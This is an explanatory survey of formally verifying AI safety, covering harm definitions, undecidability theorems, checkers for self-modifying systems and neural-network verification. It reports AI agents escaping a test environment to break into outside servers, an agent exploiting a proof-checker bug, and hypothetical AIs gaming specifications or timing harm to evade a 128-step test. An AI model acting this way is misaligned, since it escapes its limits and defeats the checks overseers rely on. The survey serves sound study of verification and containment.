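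A list of permitted sequences closes that gap. A biosafety board would sign each approved sequence with a secret cryptographic key, and the machine would provably refuse anything without a valid signature. Some advocates say the original proposal meant no more than this, although the phrase "provably safe for humans" suggests otherwise. The proof would show only that the board had approved a sequence, and the board could be wrong. Researchers would also have to wait for its approval before making anything new. The scheme would still be an improvement, because people can now buy synthesisers without any such control.

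Buyers would also need to know that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof, not a copy with a hidden back door. Advocates propose hardware that identifies itself cryptographically and erases its secret keys if it detects tampering. This makes fraud harder, but someone still has to inspect the hardware and its sensors. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't do that inspection and would have to trust whoever did.

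### What counts as harm

The signature rule is easy to write down because it doesn't mention harm. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise, since its effects depend on who follows the advice and in what circumstances. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but checking that would require a reliable way to read an AI's beliefs. They add that "harm" is vague, so people disagree about borderline cases.

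The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is that an action harms you if you would have been better off without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this definition into a formula. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but doctors prefer the first treatment, which never kills a patient who would have lived.

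Let U be how well off a patient is, and U₀ how well off the same patient would have been under a default action, here no treatment. The expected harm is the average of max(0, U₀ − U), which counts only the patients whom the treatment made worse off. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the treatment that never kills has an expected harm of 0. The other kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A cautious AI could subtract some multiple of this harm when it compares treatments, and would then make the same choice as the doctors.

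Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so survival data alone can't determine U₀. The calculation also needs a causal model of the disease and the treatment. Even a precise specification of harm can therefore give wrong results in practice if the world model is wrong.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to using a default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is much worse than the illness. If the standard prescription is the default, the formula gives zero harm, although the doctor has harmed the patient. The paper instead uses a default level of wellbeing. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than both this default and what an alternative action could have caused.

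Whether an act counts as harm then depends on the default. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

Beckers and colleagues apply their definition of harm to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. Its designers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into a safety fence instead. This injures the driver, Bob, but less badly than the collision would have. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car has harmed him, but the manufacturer can reply that the alternative was worse. Bob says that the car should have warned him, because he would have swerved to safety. The manufacturer's defence fails if the model includes a warning as an option and Bob is right that he would have avoided the crash.

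The definition doesn't settle which options belong in the model or what the default should be. Beckers and colleagues consider this a strength, because it shows exactly where people disagree. A court can hear arguments about these choices after a crash, but a verifier needs them settled before the car sets off. Deciding whether harm has occurred is also computationally intractable in general, though Beckers and colleagues expect most practical cases to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility.

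### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even if everyone agreed on what harm is, someone would still have to decide how much risk of it to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues point to societal risk curves, which limit how often accidents of each size may happen. For example, a society might tolerate an accident that kills 10 people once a century, and one that kills 1,000 people once every 100,000 years. The larger accident would cause a tenth as many deaths per year on average, so this curve limits larger accidents more strictly.

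Tegmark and Omohundro propose building part of the political process into hardware. Secure chips would enforce rules about who may change the safety rules, such as a voting procedure, and the highest rules might encode basic human values. A proof could show that the chips followed the voting procedure, but not that the voters chose well. It also couldn't settle a disagreement between two countries that chose different rules.

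### Meeting the letter of a specification

When people can't define what they want, they often specify something they can measure. Suppose a health ministry requires that no patient die in hospital. An AI running a hospital could satisfy this by sending dying patients home. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A proof that the hospital meets its specification wouldn't prevent this, because the specification would be met. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may need to be more accurate when the AI is better at planning, so a rule that works for a weak AI may fail for a strong one.

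Learning the specification from people's choices doesn't solve the problem either, because different goals can lead to the same choices. Often, even unlimited data isn't enough to tell those goals apart.

One precaution is to set a limit the AI can fully meet, instead of a score it can always push higher. An AI that only has to keep a room below 40°C gains nothing by cooling it further. This helps, but the hospital rule is also a limit the AI can fully meet. Another precaution is to specify the behaviour of a whole system rather than its parts. Engineers can require that a car never hit a pedestrian without defining what a pedestrian looks like in every image, although the world model still has to represent where pedestrians might be.

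Designers can also forbid more than they need to, but a system can satisfy a list of prohibitions by doing nothing. A chatbot that never answers, for example, gives no harmful advice. To get useful work from a system, designers must also specify what it should achieve, and that can create new loopholes.

Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with easier specifications, such as a requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. This requirement protects a system from the world, so the specification only has to describe the system and what reaches it. Protecting the world from a system is harder. For example, suppose a program sends ordinary requests to other people's databases. To prove that no series of requests will ever trigger an undiscovered bug, a verifier would need a model of every database the program might contact. To guarantee that a powerful AI will do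 no harm, a verifier would need to model people and institutions as well as databases.

### Turning intent into specifications

Researchers are also trying to help people state what they mean. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A formal specification removes the ambiguity, but only the user knows which result they want.

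Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, proposes that AI translate such requests into specifications that a computer can check. The specifications range from a few example inputs and outputs to complete descriptions from which a compiler can generate correct code. In one project, AI turned the written standards for 20 network formats into such complete descriptions. Those standards contain far more detail than a typical request.

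AI can also write a specification that looks right but isn't. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but it didn't require every shared element to appear in the result. Expert reviewers rated the specification as strong, even though a program that always returned an empty result could be proved correct under it.

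An automated check found this mistake by changing the output of a correct example and testing whether the specification rejected the changed version. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3, so a good specification would reject an empty list. The check can find only mistakes that the examples and changes happen to expose, and someone has to supply correct examples.

A system called TiCoder gets those examples from the user. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that make their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems. Lahiri also notes that it is still unclear how to specify, for example, a machine-learning pipeline.

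Claims about the world are harder to specify than operations on lists. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no generally adopted language for specifying that a claim is verifiable. To check the claim that unemployment fell, for example, a verifier needs the period, the population, the definition of unemployment and the revision of the data. If AI mistranslates the claim into logic and nobody notices, the proof certificate will be for a different claim.

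TiCoder works because a programmer can tell which of two short lists is right by looking at them. Nobody can yet judge an unfamiliar DNA sequence that way, or a plan whose effects will take years to appear.

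## What no general checker can decide

Even with a perfect specification, a computer may be unable to check whether a program meets it. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can answer certain questions about what programs will do. Researchers have since applied his reasoning to AI, but most of their theorems only rule out a checker that is right about every program. A gatekeeper doesn't need such a checker, so most of these theorems don't support some researchers' conclusion that nobody can ever verify that an advanced AI is safe.

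### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it eventually stops. A program that adds two numbers halts, and one that counts upwards forever doesn't. The halting problem is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a million steps might stop at the next step or run forever.

Suppose a checker could always correctly predict whether a program will halt. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

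In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use this result to show that no checker can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever do something harmful. For example, the harm might be opening a bank's safe. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't touch the safe, and then opens the safe. The new program opens the safe if and only if T halts, so a checker that could always predict whether a program will open the safe would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

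Even a very short program can be hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have confirmed this up to 4 × 10¹⁸ but haven't proved it, so nobody knows whether the program is safe.

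Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the problem to any property of the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. No checker can decide such a property for all programs, unless every program has it or none does. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, and some of these are easy to check, such as whether the code has more than 100 lines.

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to everyday rules for AI agents, such as staying within a refund limit or using only approved software services. Strictly, the theorem covers only a program's outputs, but the argument about the safe also covers what the program does along the way.

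### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a program that takes the state of the world as input, acts on the world, and can simulate any other program. The machine is containable if a control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and otherwise lets it act. They assume the machine can carry out at least one harmful operation in finite time. Since no program can always predict harm, they conclude no program can contain such a machine.

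The theorem depends on the requirement that a control strategy allow everything harmless. A strategy that blocked every action would protect people, but it wouldn't count as containment under this definition. So the theorem doesn't show that a superintelligence would escape.

Alfonseca and colleagues also dismiss formal verification, because it works only for restricted classes of programs and a superintelligence would need a fully general programming language. But people can prove things about a system that runs arbitrary programs. The seL4 kernel runs whatever applications its users install, and the proof about the kernel still holds because the kernel limits what those applications can do. Limits like this can keep a program from opening a safe, but they don't prevent harm to someone who follows the program's bad advice.

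### Why danger is easier to confirm than safety

Showing that a program is unsafe takes only one input that makes it do harm, which anyone can check by running the program, while showing that it is safe requires ruling out harm for every input and every number of steps. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gets its title from logicians' names for these two kinds of claim. Σ₁ statements have the form "something passes this mechanical check", and Π₁ statements have the form "everything passes this mechanical check". "This theorem has a proof" is Σ₁ because a single proof settles it.

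Kang and Kim compare two events from 2026. In July, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published about 700 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, many with computer-checked proofs. The attacking agents needed one working route, just as the mathematical AI needed one proof per theorem. OpenAI had tested the environment before the escape, but it was safe only if every possible attack would fail.

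A better AI doesn't remove this difference. Kang and Kim consider a system that proposes candidates, checks each one, and answers "none exists" after a fixed budget of attempts. They assume only that a computer can work out the proposals and the budget. If the underlying question is undecidable, meaning no program answers it correctly in every case, the system wrongly answers "none exists" for infinitely many problems. A better AI finds more exploits or proofs within the budget, but its failure to find an exploit doesn't prove that there is none.

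They also warn against concluding that nobody can prove a particular program safe. Consider a program that starts at 0, keeps adding 2 forever, and opens the safe if the count is ever odd. The count starts even and adding 2 keeps it even, so the safe never opens. This proves the program safe even though it runs forever. A property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as the count being even, is called an invariant.

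### A checker that may refuse

A checker can avoid the impossibility theorems by refusing every program it can't prove safe. For example, it could approve a program only if the program contains no instruction to open the safe, or if the checker finds, within a minute, a simple invariant showing that the program never opens it.

| Program | Does it ever open the safe? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adds two numbers and stops | No | Approve: it has no instruction to open the safe |
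| Counts up in twos forever, and opens the safe if the count is odd | No | Approve: the count is always even |
| Counts to a billion, then opens the safe | Yes | Refuse |
| Looks for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³, and opens the safe if it finds any | No | Refuse: the checker finds no proof |
| Looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and opens the safe if it finds one | Nobody knows | Refuse |
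| Runs this checker on its own code, and opens the safe if the checker approves | No | Refuse: approval would make it unsafe |

The checker never approves an unsafe program, but it refuses at least two safe ones. One is safe because no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. Mathematicians have proved this, so a checker that also accepted proof certificates could approve that program. Certificates don't help with the last program, which is safe only because the checker refuses it.

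Linux already uses a checker of this kind, the eBPF verifier, which lets small extension programs into the operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe. Pérez-Acle gives a general condition for when such a checker is good enough. The checker needs a checkable list that includes every program it must approve and no forbidden ones, and it doesn't matter how it treats other safe programs. If it must approve every safe program, no such list exists. If it only has to approve programs of a simple, recognisable form, the list can be easy to write.

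Developers can also make sure that their systems are among those a checker can approve. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI always satisfies a given judge, a program that rates each output as acceptable or not. But developers can start with components they have proved acceptable and combine them only in ways that keep the whole system acceptable. They can build infinitely many provably acceptable systems this way. Alternatively, they can add a gatekeeper that runs the judge on every output and replaces any that fails with a harmless default.

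A sound checker is also a program and can have bugs. Lean, a widely used proof checker, has a small core that decides which proofs are valid. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed several faults in this core after AI systems helped find them, and that an OpenAI agent had used one fault to prove a contradiction. Anyone who can prove a contradiction can prove anything, including that an unsafe program is safe.

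### How much a sound checker must miss

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper with two lists, one of permitted programs and one of forbidden programs. The argument assumes that programs can do any computation with no limit on time or memory, that the rules concern only visible behaviour, and that a machine can check the evidence for each entry. For the rule "never open the safe", a list can include every forbidden program and no others, but no list can include every permitted program and no others.

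The theorem is stronger for two other rules, for which neither rulebook can be exact. One requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives, and the other requires it to answer every request eventually. A program that hasn't answered a request yet may still answer it, and one that has answered a thousand requests may never answer the next.

Any sound rulebook also fails to permit infinitely many safe programs. At least one of them is only slightly longer than the program that checks the rulebook's evidence. Like the last program in the table, it searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it and opens the safe if it finds any.

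This theorem doesn't show that a checker will often refuse programs people want. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and excluded those whose behaviour the simulation couldn't determine. Only 1.6% of the rest performed the forbidden action, all within 128 steps. But an AI trying to get past a 128-step test could wait until step 129 to perform it. A sound checker would refuse that program because it accepts only programs it can prove safe.

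The self-checking program also explains a result by Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "I don't know". An earlier version of the paper called this property safety. A system is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

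In the simplest version of the proof, a system A checks whether programs always halt. One program runs A on its own code, loops forever if A outputs "halts", and halts otherwise. If A is accurate, it can't output "halts" for this program, so the program halts. People who trust A can follow this argument and know that the program halts, even though A can never output that answer.

By this definition, a system that fails on a single contrived program isn't human-level. People can solve the problem only because they assume that A is accurate, and a second AI that made the same assumption could solve it too. Accuracy in this sense also differs from ordinary safety, since an AI could help someone build a weapon without making a false claim. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore show a limit on the claims a trusted system can make about itself, but their result doesn't rule out proving that a system won't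 cause a specified harm.

A different argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) combines an AI's input, its output and a policy into one string, which is compliant if the output obeys the policy. Hasan assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of all strings are compliant, and shows that for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove that any particular string is both compliant and of complexity above n.

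If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the string. The program would need only a fixed number of bits plus roughly log₂ n bits to record n. For large n, that total is far less than n, so the string's complexity could not be above n, which contradicts the proof.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant strings above any given complexity. But the argument only rules out proving that a string is complex. If the policy is that a car drives no faster than 50 km/h, a checker can confirm with one comparison that the output complies, however complex the input camera image is. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead, but a fixed checker would have to accept those proofs, so the conclusion would rule them out too if it were correct.

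### Systems that rewrite themselves

Some AI systems propose changes to their own code, and an automated gate decides which to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. An update counts as an improvement if it raises the program's score, which is 1 if the program stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The proof assumes that an update can be any program, including one that runs the gate on itself and scores 1 only if the gate rejects it.

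Using randomness in the gate's decisions doesn't get around the theorem, even if the gate may be wrong up to a third of the time on each update. Keeping the gate's code secret doesn't either, because the update the gate fails on still exists, though it is harder to find. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human. A gate that accepts only updates with a proof of improvement is also possible, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

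Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a safe system stays safe after it modifies itself. The theorem fixes an update rule and makes three main assumptions:

- The new program's behaviour depends only on the old program's behaviour.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and remains unsafe after the update.
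- The update turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged. This is Rice's theorem applied to that property.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next update, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The paper's example contradicts the first claim. In it, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update removes every output except the one for input 0. The update makes every program unsafe, so if we know a program is safe now, we also know it will be unsafe afterwards. However, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it was safe before the update.

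The second claim also goes too far. Suppose each update adds 1 to all of a program's outputs. The program's behaviour changes every time, but if the original always gives an output, so does every updated version. The theorem doesn't apply to this update rule, because the rule never makes a safe program unsafe.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes two weaker requirements for a gate. The probabilities of wrongly accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total over all steps, while the probabilities of accepting a good change must add up to infinity. If a gate wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes, the chance that it accepts at least one of 500 independent ones is above 99%. If the error rate instead starts at 1% and halves at each step, the chance that the gate ever accepts an unsafe change is at most 2%. It is difficult for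 a gate to become that strict and still accept improvements. The paper identifies conditions under which a gate can do both and conditions under which none can.

### When memory and time are limited

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory and running time, which no real computer has. If a program must stop after T steps, a checker can run it for T steps in isolation and see whether it tries to open the safe. Under such a limit, the theorems about containment, rulebooks and self-improvement no longer rule out a checker that is always right.

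But such a checker can be very slow. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts before time runs out. If the checker decides early, it is wrong, so to be right about this program it must take about as long as the time limit. In the worst case, an infallible check is no faster than running the program in isolation.

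A memory limit has a similar effect. If a program with m bits of memory hasn't opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will never open the safe. But any checker that is always right needs roughly 2ᵐ steps for some of these programs.

Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network always halts, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each input. A checker could in principle try every input, but there are 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits, or about 10²³⁶ for a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels. An agent that calls a network repeatedly may never stop, so the problem becomes undecidable again unless the number of calls is limited.

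Gumbau Mezquita objects that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations, even though a checker can in principle decide whether it holds for a single finite system. This limit follows from a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. But a company that wants a guarantee for its own data centre doesn't need it to cover every possible computer.

Time limits also change what a guarantee means. Moser and colleagues show that with limited time and a limited number of proposals, a gate can find an update that raises the time-limited score whenever one is proposed. But that score can rise while the system gets worse. Suppose a system can solve ten tasks, though none within the time limit, so it scores 0. An update lets it solve one task in time but makes it unable to solve another. The score rises to 1, but the system can now solve only nine tasks.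 After five such updates, it scores 5 and can solve only five tasks. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

Some programs take less work to check than the worst case. On a real computer, the program that counts in twos eventually runs out of memory for its count and starts again from 0. Zero is even, so the invariant still holds. The proof needs only one extra step, whether the computer stores the count in 64 bits or a million.

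## Proving properties of a neural network

An ordinary neural network always halts, but it has too many possible inputs to check one by one, so verifiers analyze whole regions of inputs at once. They have proved properties of networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, of image classifiers with over 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and of parts of small language models.

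### What a proof can say about a network

Most proofs about a network f show that for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) has some property. The verifier looks for a counterexample, an x in X whose output lacks the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

The simplest property is a bound on the output, such as a limit on the steering angle a network can produce. The most widely studied is local robustness. A classifier that correctly labels an image x₀ as a stop sign is locally robust within ε if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel values are all within ε of those in x₀. Researchers often set ε to 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image.

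A proof can also cover average performance, for example that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs from some distribution. Someone must first define that distribution. This is easy for four whole numbers below 64, each equally likely, but nobody can write down the distribution of everything a car's camera will see.

### A network with two ReLUs

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and let

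h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 3. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the input that h₁ and h₂ share: h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1.

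We can do better by splitting the problem into cases according to the sign of each ReLU's input. Each case is easy because the network is linear within it. If both inputs are positive, y = 2x₁. If only the first is positive, y = x₁ + x₂, and if only the second is, y = x₁ − x₂. If neither is positive, y = 0. In every case y is at most 2, so the property holds.

Two ReLUs give four cases, and k ReLUs can give 2ᵏ. If k separate inputs range from −1 to 1 and each feeds its own ReLU, every combination of signs occurs. Ten ReLUs then give 1,024 cases, and each additional ReLU doubles that number.

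### Exact solvers and NP-completeness

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early attempt to get exact answers without going through every case. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Reluplex lets a candidate solution break some ReLU constraints temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

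The same paper proved that the problem is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recount in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But a method that always found a counterexample quickly, or showed that none existed, could also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

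A logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows why. Solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. The puzzle can be turned into a network whose inputs are the variables, each between 0 and 1. The term a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero if a is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between. The example clause becomes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network adds up one term for each variable and one for each clause. The total is never negative, and it is zero only if the inputs solve the puzzle, so proving that the output is always above zero means proving that the puzzle has no solution. With k variables there are 2ᵏ possible solutions, each with its own combination of ReLU signs, and a verifier that can only split cases may have to rule them out one by one.

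This is a worst case, and networks trained for practical tasks can be much easier to verify. A ReLU adds a case only if its input can change sign within the region, and in a small region many ReLUs' inputs can't.

### Bound propagation with branching

The most successful verifiers calculate bounds that are tighter than intervals and split cases only where those bounds fall short. A method called CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

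ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. When we add these, x₂ cancels and y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Without splitting any cases, CROWN therefore proves the property that interval arithmetic couldn't.

The bound of 3 doesn't prove that y is at most 2.5, so the verifier has to branch. It first splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If this is negative, h₁ is zero and y equals h₂, which is at most 2, so the verifier doesn't need to split the second ReLU. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the best bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and gets a bound of at most 2 in both halves. The verifier therefore checks three cases instead of four. In a large network, a good bound can settle a branch while hundreds of its ReLUs are still unsplit.

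The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, refines this by adjusting the slope of the line below each ReLU, anywhere between 0 and 1, to get the tightest bound. It also builds the result of each split into the bounds, so a graphics processor can work on thousands of cases together. Without splitting, the method is sound but incomplete, because it sometimes returns "unknown". Splitting makes it complete in principle, though the verifier may run out of time.

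The verifier may also run out of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, which needed about 27 gigabytes of memory, although the weights took up only about 4. Splitting the calculation across two processors halved the memory each one needed, but in deeper networks it forced the verifier to use intervals in places, which loosened some bounds by more than 700. Splitting only the storage of the weights left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by less than 40%.

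### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing scales more easily because it only has to run the network, not analyse its internal structure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They build a new classifier that adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common label.

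Suppose the network labels at least a fraction p of noisy copies as a stop sign, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns "stop sign" for every image within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. To see where the formula comes from, imagine moving the image by a distance r. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by r/σ standard deviations, and in the worst case the fraction labelled "stop sign" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, R is about 1.16.

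Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it from samples, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Doubling that radius would take around 500 trillion copies. The verifier generates the noise itself, so the usual worry that tests may not resemble deployment doesn't apply to these samples.

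The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images within a distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical input of 150,528 pixel values, moves each value by about a third of a brightness step.

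### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

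α,β-CROWN won. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. Its results varied a lot between sets:

| What the networks do | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify encoded sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
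| Classify images with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Plan power flows on a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sort images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classify photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification tools have become much faster on the aircraft networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and verifying some of the properties originally took days. Three tools now settle all 186 problems within a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

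How hard a network is to verify depends on its operations as well as its size. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, covering changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values. But it left more than a third of the problems unsettled for vision transformers with about 1/2,000 as many parameters. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The problem-setters had already made these transformers shallow and narrow to give tools a chance of solving the problems, and as a result they classified only about 60% of images correctly.

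Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result is hard to check because the problem-setters had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that reported a proof for every problem would have scored about as well.

The overall figure of 94% comes from problems that researchers chose to challenge the tools without defeating them, so it does not estimate how often verification would succeed on networks in general use. The participants also vote on which sets of problems belong in the main track. On one set, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 problems, even though researchers had specially trained the image classifiers to be robust and easy to verify. Such training lowers accuracy. On a standard ten-class task, one of these classifiers was right on 83.5% of images, and the verifier could certify 66% against changes of 2/255. A version trained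 for changes of 8/255 was right on 57%, with 35% certified.

The verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94. A false claim of proof can also go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Many verifiers analyse networks as if arithmetic were exact, but processors round their results, which can change the answer in borderline cases. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that others can check. This would make it safer to use tools such as Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent. Vibecheck came second, with no wrong answers in the main track.

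### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

The competition tools treat a network as a large set of arithmetic operations. A proof can be much shorter if someone has reverse-engineered how the trained network does its task, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs this way in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

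Researchers trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list. With four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. Longer lists have too many possibilities to check this way. But these models put more attention on larger numbers, then copy the number with the most attention. A proof can therefore check groups of lists together by showing that the largest number gets enough attention even in the worst case within a group. This proof is shorter, but it guarantees a lower accuracy than the true one, because the model does better on some lists than in the worst case.

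Gross and colleagues built 102 such proof strategies and tested them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

The main obstacle was the part of each model that nobody could explain. An incomplete explanation of a model leaves many small errors, and a worst-case proof must cover the case where they all add up in the same direction. For example, 1,000 errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically total around 0.3, but the proof has to allow for 10. These errors compound as the network gets larger, so the approach depends on explanations that leave very little out.

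### Transformers and language models

Language models add a further difficulty because their inputs are strings of tokens (words or parts of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of length 20. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to try all of them. It proposes instead restricting the inputs to a set with a simple structure, such as sentences that follow a fixed grammar, and reasoning about that structure.

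Another approach is to verify what happens to embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which other tokens to draw information from. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that detect repeated names.

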